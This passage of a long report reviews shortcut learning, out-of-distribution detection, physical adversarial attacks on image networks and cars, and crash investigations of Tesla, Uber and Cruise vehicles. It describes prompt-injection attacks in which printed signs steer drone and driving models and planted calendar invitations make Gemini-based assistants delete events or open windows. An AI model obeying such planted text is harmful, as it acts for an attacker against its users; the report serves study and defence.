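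Existing theory gave no reason to expect such regularity. It limits the difference between the two accuracies only to the distance between the two distributions, and for realistic changes that limit is loose enough to allow almost any pattern. In the experiments, more data of the same kind, longer training and different settings all moved models along the same line. A company that improves its model's ordinary test score can therefore often expect better results in new conditions too, though those results may still be well below the test score.

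This pattern has exceptions. Models that scored 95% on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than a coin toss, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Adding random noise to small photographs also broke the pattern. *Deconstructing Distributions*, a 2022 paper on the scores of individual images, describes a set of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs on which models lost about 20 points as they improved from 60% to 80% on the standard test. The researchers picked the photographs to produce this reversal, so the result shows that it can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

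Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that accuracy on new data can fall as accuracy on the original data rises, even when nobody has selected the images. This can happen when some training labels are wrong and the examples contain enough irrelevant details. A model can fit the wrong labels only by using those details, which vary in new data and so cause extra mistakes.

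*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) lets an engineer check whether the line holds before paying people to label new images, by counting how often two models give the same answer. When accuracy follows a line, agreement between models follows nearly the same one, and when accuracy fits a line poorly, so does agreement. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods that predict accuracy on new data, found that these methods fail on groups of images defined by strong misleading cues, where shortcuts hurt accuracy most.

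### What broader training changes

The best evidence that larger models will overcome these problems comes from networks like CLIP. Training on more ImageNet photographs moves a model along the line that relates accuracy on the original test to accuracy under new conditions. Training on a different and much wider range of images can raise accuracy under new conditions above that line. A likely reason is that shortcuts become less useful. In a collection drawn from the whole internet, some cows stand on beaches and some chairs lie on their sides, so background and position predict the label less well.

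The experiments of 2018 and 2019 therefore overstate how fragile a good image network is now, at least on everyday photographs. How much broad training helps still depends on what the data covers. Miller and colleagues found that models first trained on ImageNet followed the usual trend line on satellite images but a different one on animal photographs. Despite its broad training, the original CLIP correctly identified only about a third of the American animals at the new locations.

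Vision-language models still rely on shortcuts despite their broad training. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports a 2025 experiment with two of them, Llama 3.2 (11 billion weights) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion). The researchers trained the models further on images with many kinds of misleading cue, then tested them on kinds that were not in the training. The more kinds the training included, the better both models did on the new ones, but their accuracy on ordinary images fell. The researchers suspected that the models had replaced old shortcuts with new ones. Both models are small by present standards, so the result may not apply to the largest systems.

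*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argued that vision-language models and the robots that use them remain brittle in new conditions. It said that they invent details, misjudge where things are and give unreliable estimates of their own confidence. It is a position paper and does not measure these failures, but recent experiments with robot arms support part of its argument.

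### Shortcuts in robot control

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Many recent policies start from a vision-language model and then train on recordings of people operating robots. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, has over a million such recordings. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

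The problem lies in how people built the collection. Each laboratory recorded its own tasks with its own cameras, so the look of a scene reveals which laboratory it came from, and therefore which tasks are likely. Xing and colleagues worked this out for two equally large sets of recordings that share no tasks and no camera views. Within each set, they assumed, task and view are independent. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each fully determines the other), the link between task and view in the combined data is

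link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and views inside the two sets, in bits. If each set has one task and one view, C is 0 and the link is 1, so a policy can ignore the instruction and go by the view alone. If each set has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, each of these adds 2 bits. C is then 8, and the link falls to one third.

The researchers confirmed this on a real arm. They trained a policy called π₀ on one object filmed from one camera position and another object filmed from a second position. When they swapped the positions, the arm succeeded in only 20% of attempts and often carried out the other task. Adding recordings of a third object from both positions raised success to 75%. But variety alone is not enough. In a simulation with another policy, going from two camera views to ten reduced success to zero, because each task had its own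 view and the policy could still identify the task from the view.

In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added distractions to the scene without changing the camera. They trained π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, on five jobs with 300 demonstrations each. They ran each job 30 times in the usual scene and 30 times with a distraction, such as spare furniture parts, socks on the table or an open cabinet door. The success rate for assembling a drawer fell from 73% to 30%, and the average across the five jobs fell from 60% to 27%.

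Clutter can also get in a robot arm's way, so the drop alone does not prove that the policy had learned a shortcut. Better evidence came when the researchers added a penalty to the training loss for giving weight to parts of the image irrelevant to the job. Average success was then 69% in the usual scene and 53% with distractions. The objects on the table were the same as before, so physical obstruction cannot explain most of the original drop. A gap of about 16 points remained, and the method requires people to mark the relevant parts of many images.

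### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If engineers can't train a system for every condition, they may still want it to detect inputs that differ from its training data. This is called out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores how unusual each input is, for example by measuring the distance between the network's features for this image and its features for the training images. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can slow down, stop or call a person. A false alarm interrupts normal work, and a miss leaves the network to process an input it may get wrong.

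Suppose a camera takes 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Scores for familiar images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An obvious change, such as mud across the lens, moves the mean to 4, and a subtle one, such as slight haze, moves it to 0.5.

| Threshold | False alarms among 9,900 familiar images | Caught, if all 100 changes are obvious | Caught, if all 100 are subtle |
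|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 495 | 99 | 13 |
| 3.09 | 10 | 82 | fewer than 1 |

At the lower threshold the detector finds nearly all the mud, but five alarms out of six are false, and it misses 87 of the 100 hazy images. The higher threshold removes almost all the false alarms but leaves the detector no real chance of noticing haze. No threshold solves this, because the scores for hazy and clear images overlap almost completely.

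Averaging scores over many images helps detect a change that lasts. The mean score of 100 independent images has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a steady shift of 0.5 stands out. Video frames taken moments apart are too similar to count as independent, so a real system would need to average over a longer period. Averaging doesn't help with a strange object that appears for one second, because there are too few independent frames of it.

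An unusual score is also not the same as a likely mistake. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a network that reads traffic signs. Engineers first define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car is supposed to work. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside that domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training images may include too few examples. The settings the engineers chose may also have kept the network from learning a sign that the training images do contain. A detector that compares inputs with the training images has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign but almost no chance of flagging the sign the network failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training images.

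Checking whether an input resembles the training data can also miss failures caused by shortcuts, because a photograph can match that data in nearly every respect and differ only in the cue the network relies on. Kim and colleagues added that checking the input is not enough for models that write text or plan actions, because these models can produce an untrustworthy answer to an ordinary image.

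### From a controlled test to a failure rate

The strength of all these experiments is control. Sun and colleagues added the distractions and kept the task the same, so they know the distractions caused the failures. But because they chose the conditions, their results do not give a failure rate for a robot at work. The drawer policy failed in 27% of runs without spare parts on the table and 70% with them. It would fail about 31% of the time if one table in ten had spare parts on it, and about 49% if half did. Estimating its failure rate at work would require checking how many tables there have spare parts on them.

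The scores also give every failure the same weight. A half-built drawer and a crushed finger would each lower the success rate by one run. When a camera trap mislabels a coyote as a bobcat, a biologist has only to correct the label. Finding out how often such errors happen outside the laboratory, and whom they hurt, requires records of systems in use.

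## Attack experiments on real signs, devices and robots

A failure that needs rare conditions can become common if somebody creates those conditions deliberately. The adversarial examples described earlier required access to the digital file, because the attacker had to set each pixel value exactly. A car or security camera takes its own pictures, so an outsider can change only the scene in front of it. Printing, distance, viewing angle and lighting then alter the pixel values before they reach the network. Until 2016 nobody knew whether small calculated changes would survive these distortions.

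### Printed photographs and a plastic turtle

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used an office printer and a phone to test whether altered images still fool a network after being printed and photographed. They changed each colour value in ImageNet photographs by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 and printed the results. They photographed the prints in normal indoor light, with the phone pointed roughly straight at the paper, and ran the cropped pictures through a standard network. They tested each version of the attack on 102 randomly chosen images. With the single-step attack described earlier, the network got 79.8% of the unaltered prints right and 36.4% of the altered ones. Its accuracy on the altered digital files was 36.3%, so printing and photographing them hardly weakened the attack.

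A more refined attack survived printing much less well. It altered each image in many small steps towards the label the network considered least likely, which cut accuracy on the digital files to 1.0%. When the images were printed and photographed, accuracy rose to 60.0%, not far below the 71.1% for unaltered prints. The finer changes depended on exact pixel values, and the printer and camera destroyed most of them.

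*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a way around this problem. The researchers used the network's outputs for photographs of the prints to calculate their changes, and accuracy fell to zero in many cases. But they used only six images, and found that distortion from printing was still the main obstacle.

A solid object is harder to disguise because a camera may see it from any side. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) looked for surface colours that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer, on average, over many simulated views. The simulation varied the distance, rotation and lighting, and included errors in the printed colours. The team then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer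 in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong answer in 31 and was right in 10. It recognised unaltered copies of both objects every time.

The more kinds of variation the researchers included to make the attack reliable, the more they generally had to change the object's appearance. They also had full access to the network they were attacking, as Kurakin and his co-authors did in their main experiment. An attacker outside a car company would normally have to develop the attack on a different network and hope that it also worked on the car's.

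### Stickers on stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern meant to pass for graffiti or art. They photographed it from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away (about 1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees to the side, although they tested the widest angle only at the shortest distance. Their network classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 pictures. In four of them the probability was below 50%, so a system with a strict threshold might have rejected those results.

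The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph while a phone in the car recorded video. The network misread the sign as the speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames. On a second network, a similar attack worked in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the sampled video frames.

These networks were classifiers, which assign a label to a picture that shows mostly one object. The researchers had cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When they made the crop partly random, the share of pictures classified as the speed limit the attack intended fell to an average of 70% for the first network and 60% for the second. But the first network still mislabelled the sign in 90% of cases and the second in 100%, and failing to recognise a stop sign may be dangerous whichever wrong label the network gives it.

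A car needs a detector, which finds the sign in a whole street scene, draws a box around it and labels it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors on the pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both found these signs about as well as ordinary ones. One likely reason is that a detector's boxes are imprecise, so the sticker pattern appears at a different position and size inside the box each time. Cropping by hand removes much of that variation. The classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where an attacker may need to change fewer pixels to change the label.

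Lu and his co-authors claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on a detector, not that detectors were immune. Eykholt and his co-authors soon reported that an improved version of their method could fool one. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) points out that such attacks require altering every object the attacker wants misread, and that people can see the changes. It proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, which avoids both problems but requires the attacker to reach the camera.

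### Tests on commercial cars

Car makers keep their software secret, so an attacker has to design the stickers using a public neural network and then try them on the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs made without access to the car's software consistently fooled a commercial recognition system in real driving. This result for one system is weak evidence about others.

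*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) was presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, and designed each attack on two public networks. They tested the attacks on stop signs and 25 mph signs, depending on which each car could recognise, and ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

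In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect. The other two worked every time, and both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over to another network. The overall rate understates the risk for the vulnerable car because it includes three other models that did better.

Wang and his co-authors suspected that the cars' memory explained much of the difference. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly. A car with such a memory has to detect a sign only once on the way towards it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants the car to register a false sign has to succeed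 only once. If there are m such moments, and the attack works at each with probability x independently of the others, then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of inserting a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign about 3% of the time and inserts a false one about 97% of the time. Averaging over video frames would give both attacks a success rate of 50%. When the researchers applied a calculation of this kind to their version of the Eykholt stickers, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attacker had full access to the network. The stickers worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

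Memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance, because the one car that did not store the sign resisted all six attacks tried on it, while the car that the attacks fooled did store signs. Differences between the cars' networks and the public ones probably matter too. The test conditions may also have favoured the cars. The researchers drove at 5 mph, the limit in the rooftop car park they used, which gave each car more time to detect a sign than it would have on a road. On the cars, they tested only attacks that hide signs, although by their own formula it should be easier to make a car detect a false sign.

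These experiments measured whether the car displayed the sign, not how it drove. A driver can still see a stop sign that the car fails to display. In a driverless car, misreading one sign need not cause a crash, because the car might have other sensors that detect crossing traffic or a map that lists the sign, although a map does not help with a temporary sign put up that morning.

### Commands carried by sound and light

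Attackers can also hide commands from people in audio that a machine still recognises. In a 2016 experiment described by Kurakin and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and others used recordings that mobile phones recognised as commands but people heard as an unintelligible voice. A listener would still notice a strange noise. A true adversarial audio example would be less conspicuous because it would sound like something harmless, such as a song.

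Some attacks exploit a weakness in the microphone rather than in the recognition network. People can't hear ultrasound, but a microphone's electronics slightly distort the signals they receive, and this distortion can turn a command carried on an ultrasonic tone back into a signal at ordinary speech frequencies. The assistant then processes it like any other speech. Some microphones also respond to a laser beam as they would to a voice if the beam's brightness follows the sound wave of a recorded command.

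Ultrasound fades quickly in air, so an ultrasound attack needs a suitable loudspeaker fairly close to the device. A laser can work from farther away, but it needs a clear line of sight and accurate aim at the microphone. Retraining the speech recogniser may not help against either attack, because the signal it receives contains the words of the command. Filtering out ultrasound or shielding the microphone from light deals with the cause more directly. A maker can also limit the harm from any false command by requiring a PIN before the assistant unlocks a door.

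### Text taken as an instruction

The stop-sign attacks make a network misread a sign, but a vision-language model can also be attacked with text that it reads correctly. Such a model can't reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from instructions printed on a piece of cardboard in front of the camera. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for planting instructions in material that a model will process.

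Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs with written commands on drones and vehicles controlled by models that interpret images and text. Simple signs sometimes failed. When an attacker held up a sign reading "Proceed" at a crossing with pedestrians, a driving system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o still decided to stop, but it decided to go when the same word appeared in different colours. The researchers therefore used an automated search to find wording and appearance that worked across many images of a scene, including some not used in the search.

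The highest success rates in simulation were 95.5% for a drone system that follows objects, 81.8% for the driving system and 72.8% for a drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, the rate reached at least 87%. These are the best results for each task, so they don't measure how well an average sign would work. The attacks also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish. The attacker could query the target model beforehand and knew the operator's instructions to the model, but not the model's weights. Companies sometimes publish such instructions or let them leak, but an attacker cannot rely on this.

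Messages can exploit the same weakness in home assistants. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, planted instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents sent to users of assistants based on Google's Gemini models. When the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up, the assistant loaded the planted text along with the real appointments. The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts, including deleting calendar events, streaming video of the user, switching on a boiler and opening the windows of a flat.

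They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. The ratings combine the possible harm with how practical the attack is, based on factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation time needed, so the 73% is not a success rate. An opened window counts as severe, for example, because a burglar might climb in, while a boiler switched on counts as moderate. A different scoring scheme could give a different percentage for the same attacks. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, adds that the calendar attack works only if the user asks about events, and not every time even then.

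The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google replied that it had added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers that look for planted instructions. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on products in use. Nassi and colleagues estimated that defences could lower the risk to between very low and medium. Asking for confirmation is probably the most dependable of Google's changes, because it does not require the assistant to recognise the attack, but it fails if people press "yes" out of habit.

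### Missing objects and misplaced boxes

An attack can make a system overlook a person or report the person in the wrong place. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) measured these two failures separately in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. They tested six detectors and five vision-language models with at most about 3 billion weights, small enough to run inside a vehicle or camera. For each model, they designed a square pattern to stop it from finding a person and digitally added the pattern to the middle of the person in every test photograph.

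Any patch covers part of the body, so some failures might have nothing to do with the pattern. The researchers therefore counted only photographs in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. The failures fell into three groups: omissions, in which the model gave no usable box; substitutions, in which it put the box around the patch; and displacements, in which the box matched neither the patch nor the person.

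The table gives the results for four of the models, as percentages of the photographs counted. "Misplaced box" combines substitution and displacement. The street scenes come from a collection recorded by Waymo, a driverless taxi company, and were not used to design the patches.

| Model | Ordinary photographs: no box | Ordinary photographs: misplaced box | Street scenes: no box | Street scenes: misplaced box |
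|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | 72.8 | 5.5 | 81.5 | 4.6 |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector that takes text) | 49.4 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 53.3 |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 56.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 0.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 39.7 |

The format of a model's output explains much of the difference. InternVL3-2B produces a special marker before it gives a box, so an attack that makes the marker unlikely removes the box. Qwen3-VL-2B writes the coordinates as ordinary text whether or not it has located the person, so the attack can only move the box. The attack therefore succeeded less often against Qwen3-VL-2B on ordinary photographs, but each time it did, the model put the box in the wrong place.

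A misplaced box is harder for the rest of a driving system to detect than a missing one. If a program requests a person's position and gets nothing back, it can slow the car or try another sensor. A misplaced box has the same format as a correct one, and these vision-language models give no confidence score with it, so the planning software may use the false position directly. For a person who appears 170 pixels tall and 60 wide, the patch in this experiment would be 30 pixels high. If the model drew its box around the patch, software that estimates distance from the box's height would place the person nearly six times too far away, and the car might brake much too late.

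Omissions can also be hard to notice. A detector should draw no box on an empty road, so a missed pedestrian looks the same as no pedestrian unless another sensor or an earlier video frame shows that somebody is there. Some displaced boxes may do little harm, since a box that partly covers the person can still fail the overlap test, and under the scoring this counts as the same error as a box on the far side of the street. A tracking program that compares successive frames might catch a box that suddenly jumps, but it would miss a steady error.

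The failure rates are for an attacker with full access to each model, and nobody printed the patches or photographed them on a real person. The rates also depend on small choices by the operator. With the same patch, one vision-language model's failure rate rose from 9.2% to 42.7% when the researchers reworded the request to find the person. InternVL3-2B found only 27.6% of people in the street scenes even without a patch, so its results there cover only that minority.

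### Few attacks on record

Despite these demonstrations, there are few documented cases of anyone using such attacks to cause harm. In 2025 Nassi and colleagues gave this as one reason companies tended to rate the risk as low.

One explanation is that many attacks stop working when the target changes. The ordinary photographs used by Liang and colleagues include people in shirts printed with patterns designed to defeat older detectors. Every newer model detected at least 95% of these people when the researchers added no patch of their own. An attacker who prints such a shirt may not know which model a particular camera uses, or when the maker will replace that model.

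Criminals also have simpler methods. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover or remove it, which works on human drivers too and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Stickers that affect only certain cars have a much narrower use, and it is hard to see how most people would benefit from them.

Investigators may also miss some attacks. Burbano and colleagues described an attacker who shows a message on a removable display and then deletes it. If the vehicle kept no images, investigators might mistake its error for an ordinary recognition failure. There may therefore have been somewhat more attacks than the few that are known, but this gives no reason to think that they are common.

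Planted messages may make attacks more common, because they take much less effort than altering objects. A sticker affects only the vehicles that pass it, and the attacker has to go there to put it up. An attacker can send the same calendar invitation to thousands of people from anywhere, using only their email addresses. The scarcity of attacks on road signs is therefore weak evidence of how many people will try planted messages.

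## Crash investigations: what the car perceived and what it did

A car with driving software records much of what its sensors detect and what its software commands. After a serious crash, investigators can use these records to reconstruct what went wrong, sometimes to within a fraction of a second. Two federal agencies do most of this work in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car makers and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

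To avoid a collision, the software has to recognise what is on the road and predict where it will move. Engineers choose in advance how the car should respond, for example how hard it may brake. A person is often supposed to watch and take over if necessary. In each of the cases below, more than one of these steps failed.

### Williston, 2016: a truck across the road

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. The weather was clear and the road dry. The driver was using Autopilot, a Tesla system that controls the car's speed, keeps its distance from the car ahead and steers within the lane. The industry calls this Level 2, or partial, automation, and the driver has to watch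 the road the whole time.

The Tesla's data contained no sign that it had detected the truck, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Autopilot did not slow down, the collision warning did not sound and the emergency brakes did not activate. The likely reason, according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), lies in the design of the emergency braking system, which braked only if its camera and radar both detected a hazard. The camera's processor relied on a large collection of images of the backs of vehicles and did not count the side of a trailer as a target. The radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla.

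Up to the 2016 model year, none of the dozen other manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed their emergency braking for crossing traffic either. In NHTSA's track tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. Earlier research had found that a crossing vehicle stays in the sensors' view only briefly, and that a system sensitive enough to brake for it might also brake when nothing was there.

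Tesla's manual limited automatic steering to roads with entry and exit ramps and required a fully attentive driver. The road at Williston had ordinary junctions, but the software did not enforce the manual's limit. It classed the road as "preferred" and would have let the car travel at up to 90 mph. Part of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system was meant to work, was therefore only advice to the driver. The software already used map data on road types to restrict speed, so Tesla could probably have used such data to restrict automatic steering too.

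The driver could have seen the truck for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash by the NTSB's calculation, and for at least seven by NHTSA's. At 74 mph, a car travels about 345 metres in 10.4 seconds, and hard braking from that speed takes roughly 80 metres. He did not brake or steer. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip, during which the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It had shown him seven visual warnings and sounded a chime after six of them, and each time he touched the wheel and Autopilot stayed on.

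The two agencies reached different conclusions from largely the same facts. The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and said Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. NHTSA found no defect, because the systems had worked as designed. These conclusions are compatible, since a system can work as designed and still make a crash more likely. Tesla later shortened the time before most hands-off warnings and made automatic steering unavailable for an hour after a driver ignored three alerts. Crossing trucks remained a problem. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which another Tesla passed under a trailer and lost its roof.

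### Tempe, 2018: a person with six labels' worth of history

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Unlike the Tesla at Williston, it detected the obstacle early. Its radar first picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres ahead. The table, based on the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, shows how the system then labelled her and what it predicted she would do.

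| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
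| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software never labelled her a pedestrian. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design did not account for people doing that. The software could label unknown objects "other", which a classifier that must choose among known classes cannot do, but it treated such objects as stationary.

The changing labels also ruined the prediction. To estimate how fast something is moving, a program needs at least two positions:

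velocity = (position now − earlier position) / time between them

Whenever the label changed, Uber's software stopped using the object's earlier positions. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, or about two traffic lanes, so her full track would probably have shown that she was heading for the car's lane. But keeping the track would not have been enough on its own. Even when the label briefly stayed the same, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's, because it treated vehicles and bicycles as following the traffic.

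The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was moving at 43 mph. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. After the delay, the car could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help the operator.

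We can estimate what the delay cost. If a car travelling at speed v brakes with deceleration a over a distance d, its remaining speed is

√(v² − 2ad)

The car was travelling at 19.2 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the woman. At Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², it would have needed about 26 metres to stop, so it would still have hit her. But if it had braked at that limit immediately, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this, because Uber also let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the limit would have taken 1.4 seconds. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the car brake even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact, and let braking increase by up to 20 m/s² each second.

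Uber also made the software keep an object's track when its label changed. The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of the software. Uber said this version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was the company's own simulation of a crash it already knew about. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much each repair helped.

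The operator in the driver's seat was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before impact. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. The car's design relied on the operator in an emergency, but Uber had removed several safeguards that could have helped if she missed one. Less than five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). Its software also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies.

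### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had just knocked into its lane. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined their reports into one timeline. Neither firm was disinterested, and Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. Even so, the reports contain much that is unfavourable to Cruise.

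The woman had crossed the taxi's lane against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its software had predicted paths for her and for a Nissan in that lane that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of one. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did.

She entered the taxi's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her if it had started braking immediately. Instead it sent the brake command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Cruise employees said it was unrealistic to expect the taxi to foresee such an event, but Exponent thought at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

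The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and started moving again 0.05 seconds later. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view near the bumper. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them.

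Cruise had programmed the taxi to pull over after certain collisions, to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. This makes sense after most minor crashes, because another vehicle may hit a car that stops in a traffic lane. Suppose that stopping in the lane leads to a second serious injury in 1 of every 1,000 crashes, that pulling over always prevents that injury, and that moving the car with somebody underneath always causes an equally serious one. Pulling over is then the worse choice whenever the chance that somebody is trapped underneath exceeds about 1 in 1,000. The taxi had just hit something after tracking a pedestrian directly in front of it, so the chance was far higher than that.

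The taxi dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet) at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for up to 30 metres, and stopped only because her body made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already pulling over, and it did not need their permission. Koopman argued that a car that may have hit a pedestrian should wait for permission. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

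Exponent identified no hardware or software fault. As at Williston, the parts worked as their makers intended, but the design did not cover the situation. Cruise said California suspended its driverless permits on October 24, partly because the company had failed, in a meeting the morning after the crash, to tell officials about the dragging.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, also requires a driver who watches the road, but it can drive on city streets and make turns. In mid-2021 Tesla began phasing out radar and relying on cameras alone. It added software to detect when the cameras' view was poor and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating this safeguard in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility.

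By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, including one that killed a person in November 2023. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. As the earlier example of haze showed, a slight loss of visibility is hard to detect without many false alarms. Tesla's responses also revealed crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

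Tesla started work on an improved version of the safeguard on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that it would probably not have helped in the other six. Even in the three, an earlier warning might still have come too late. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

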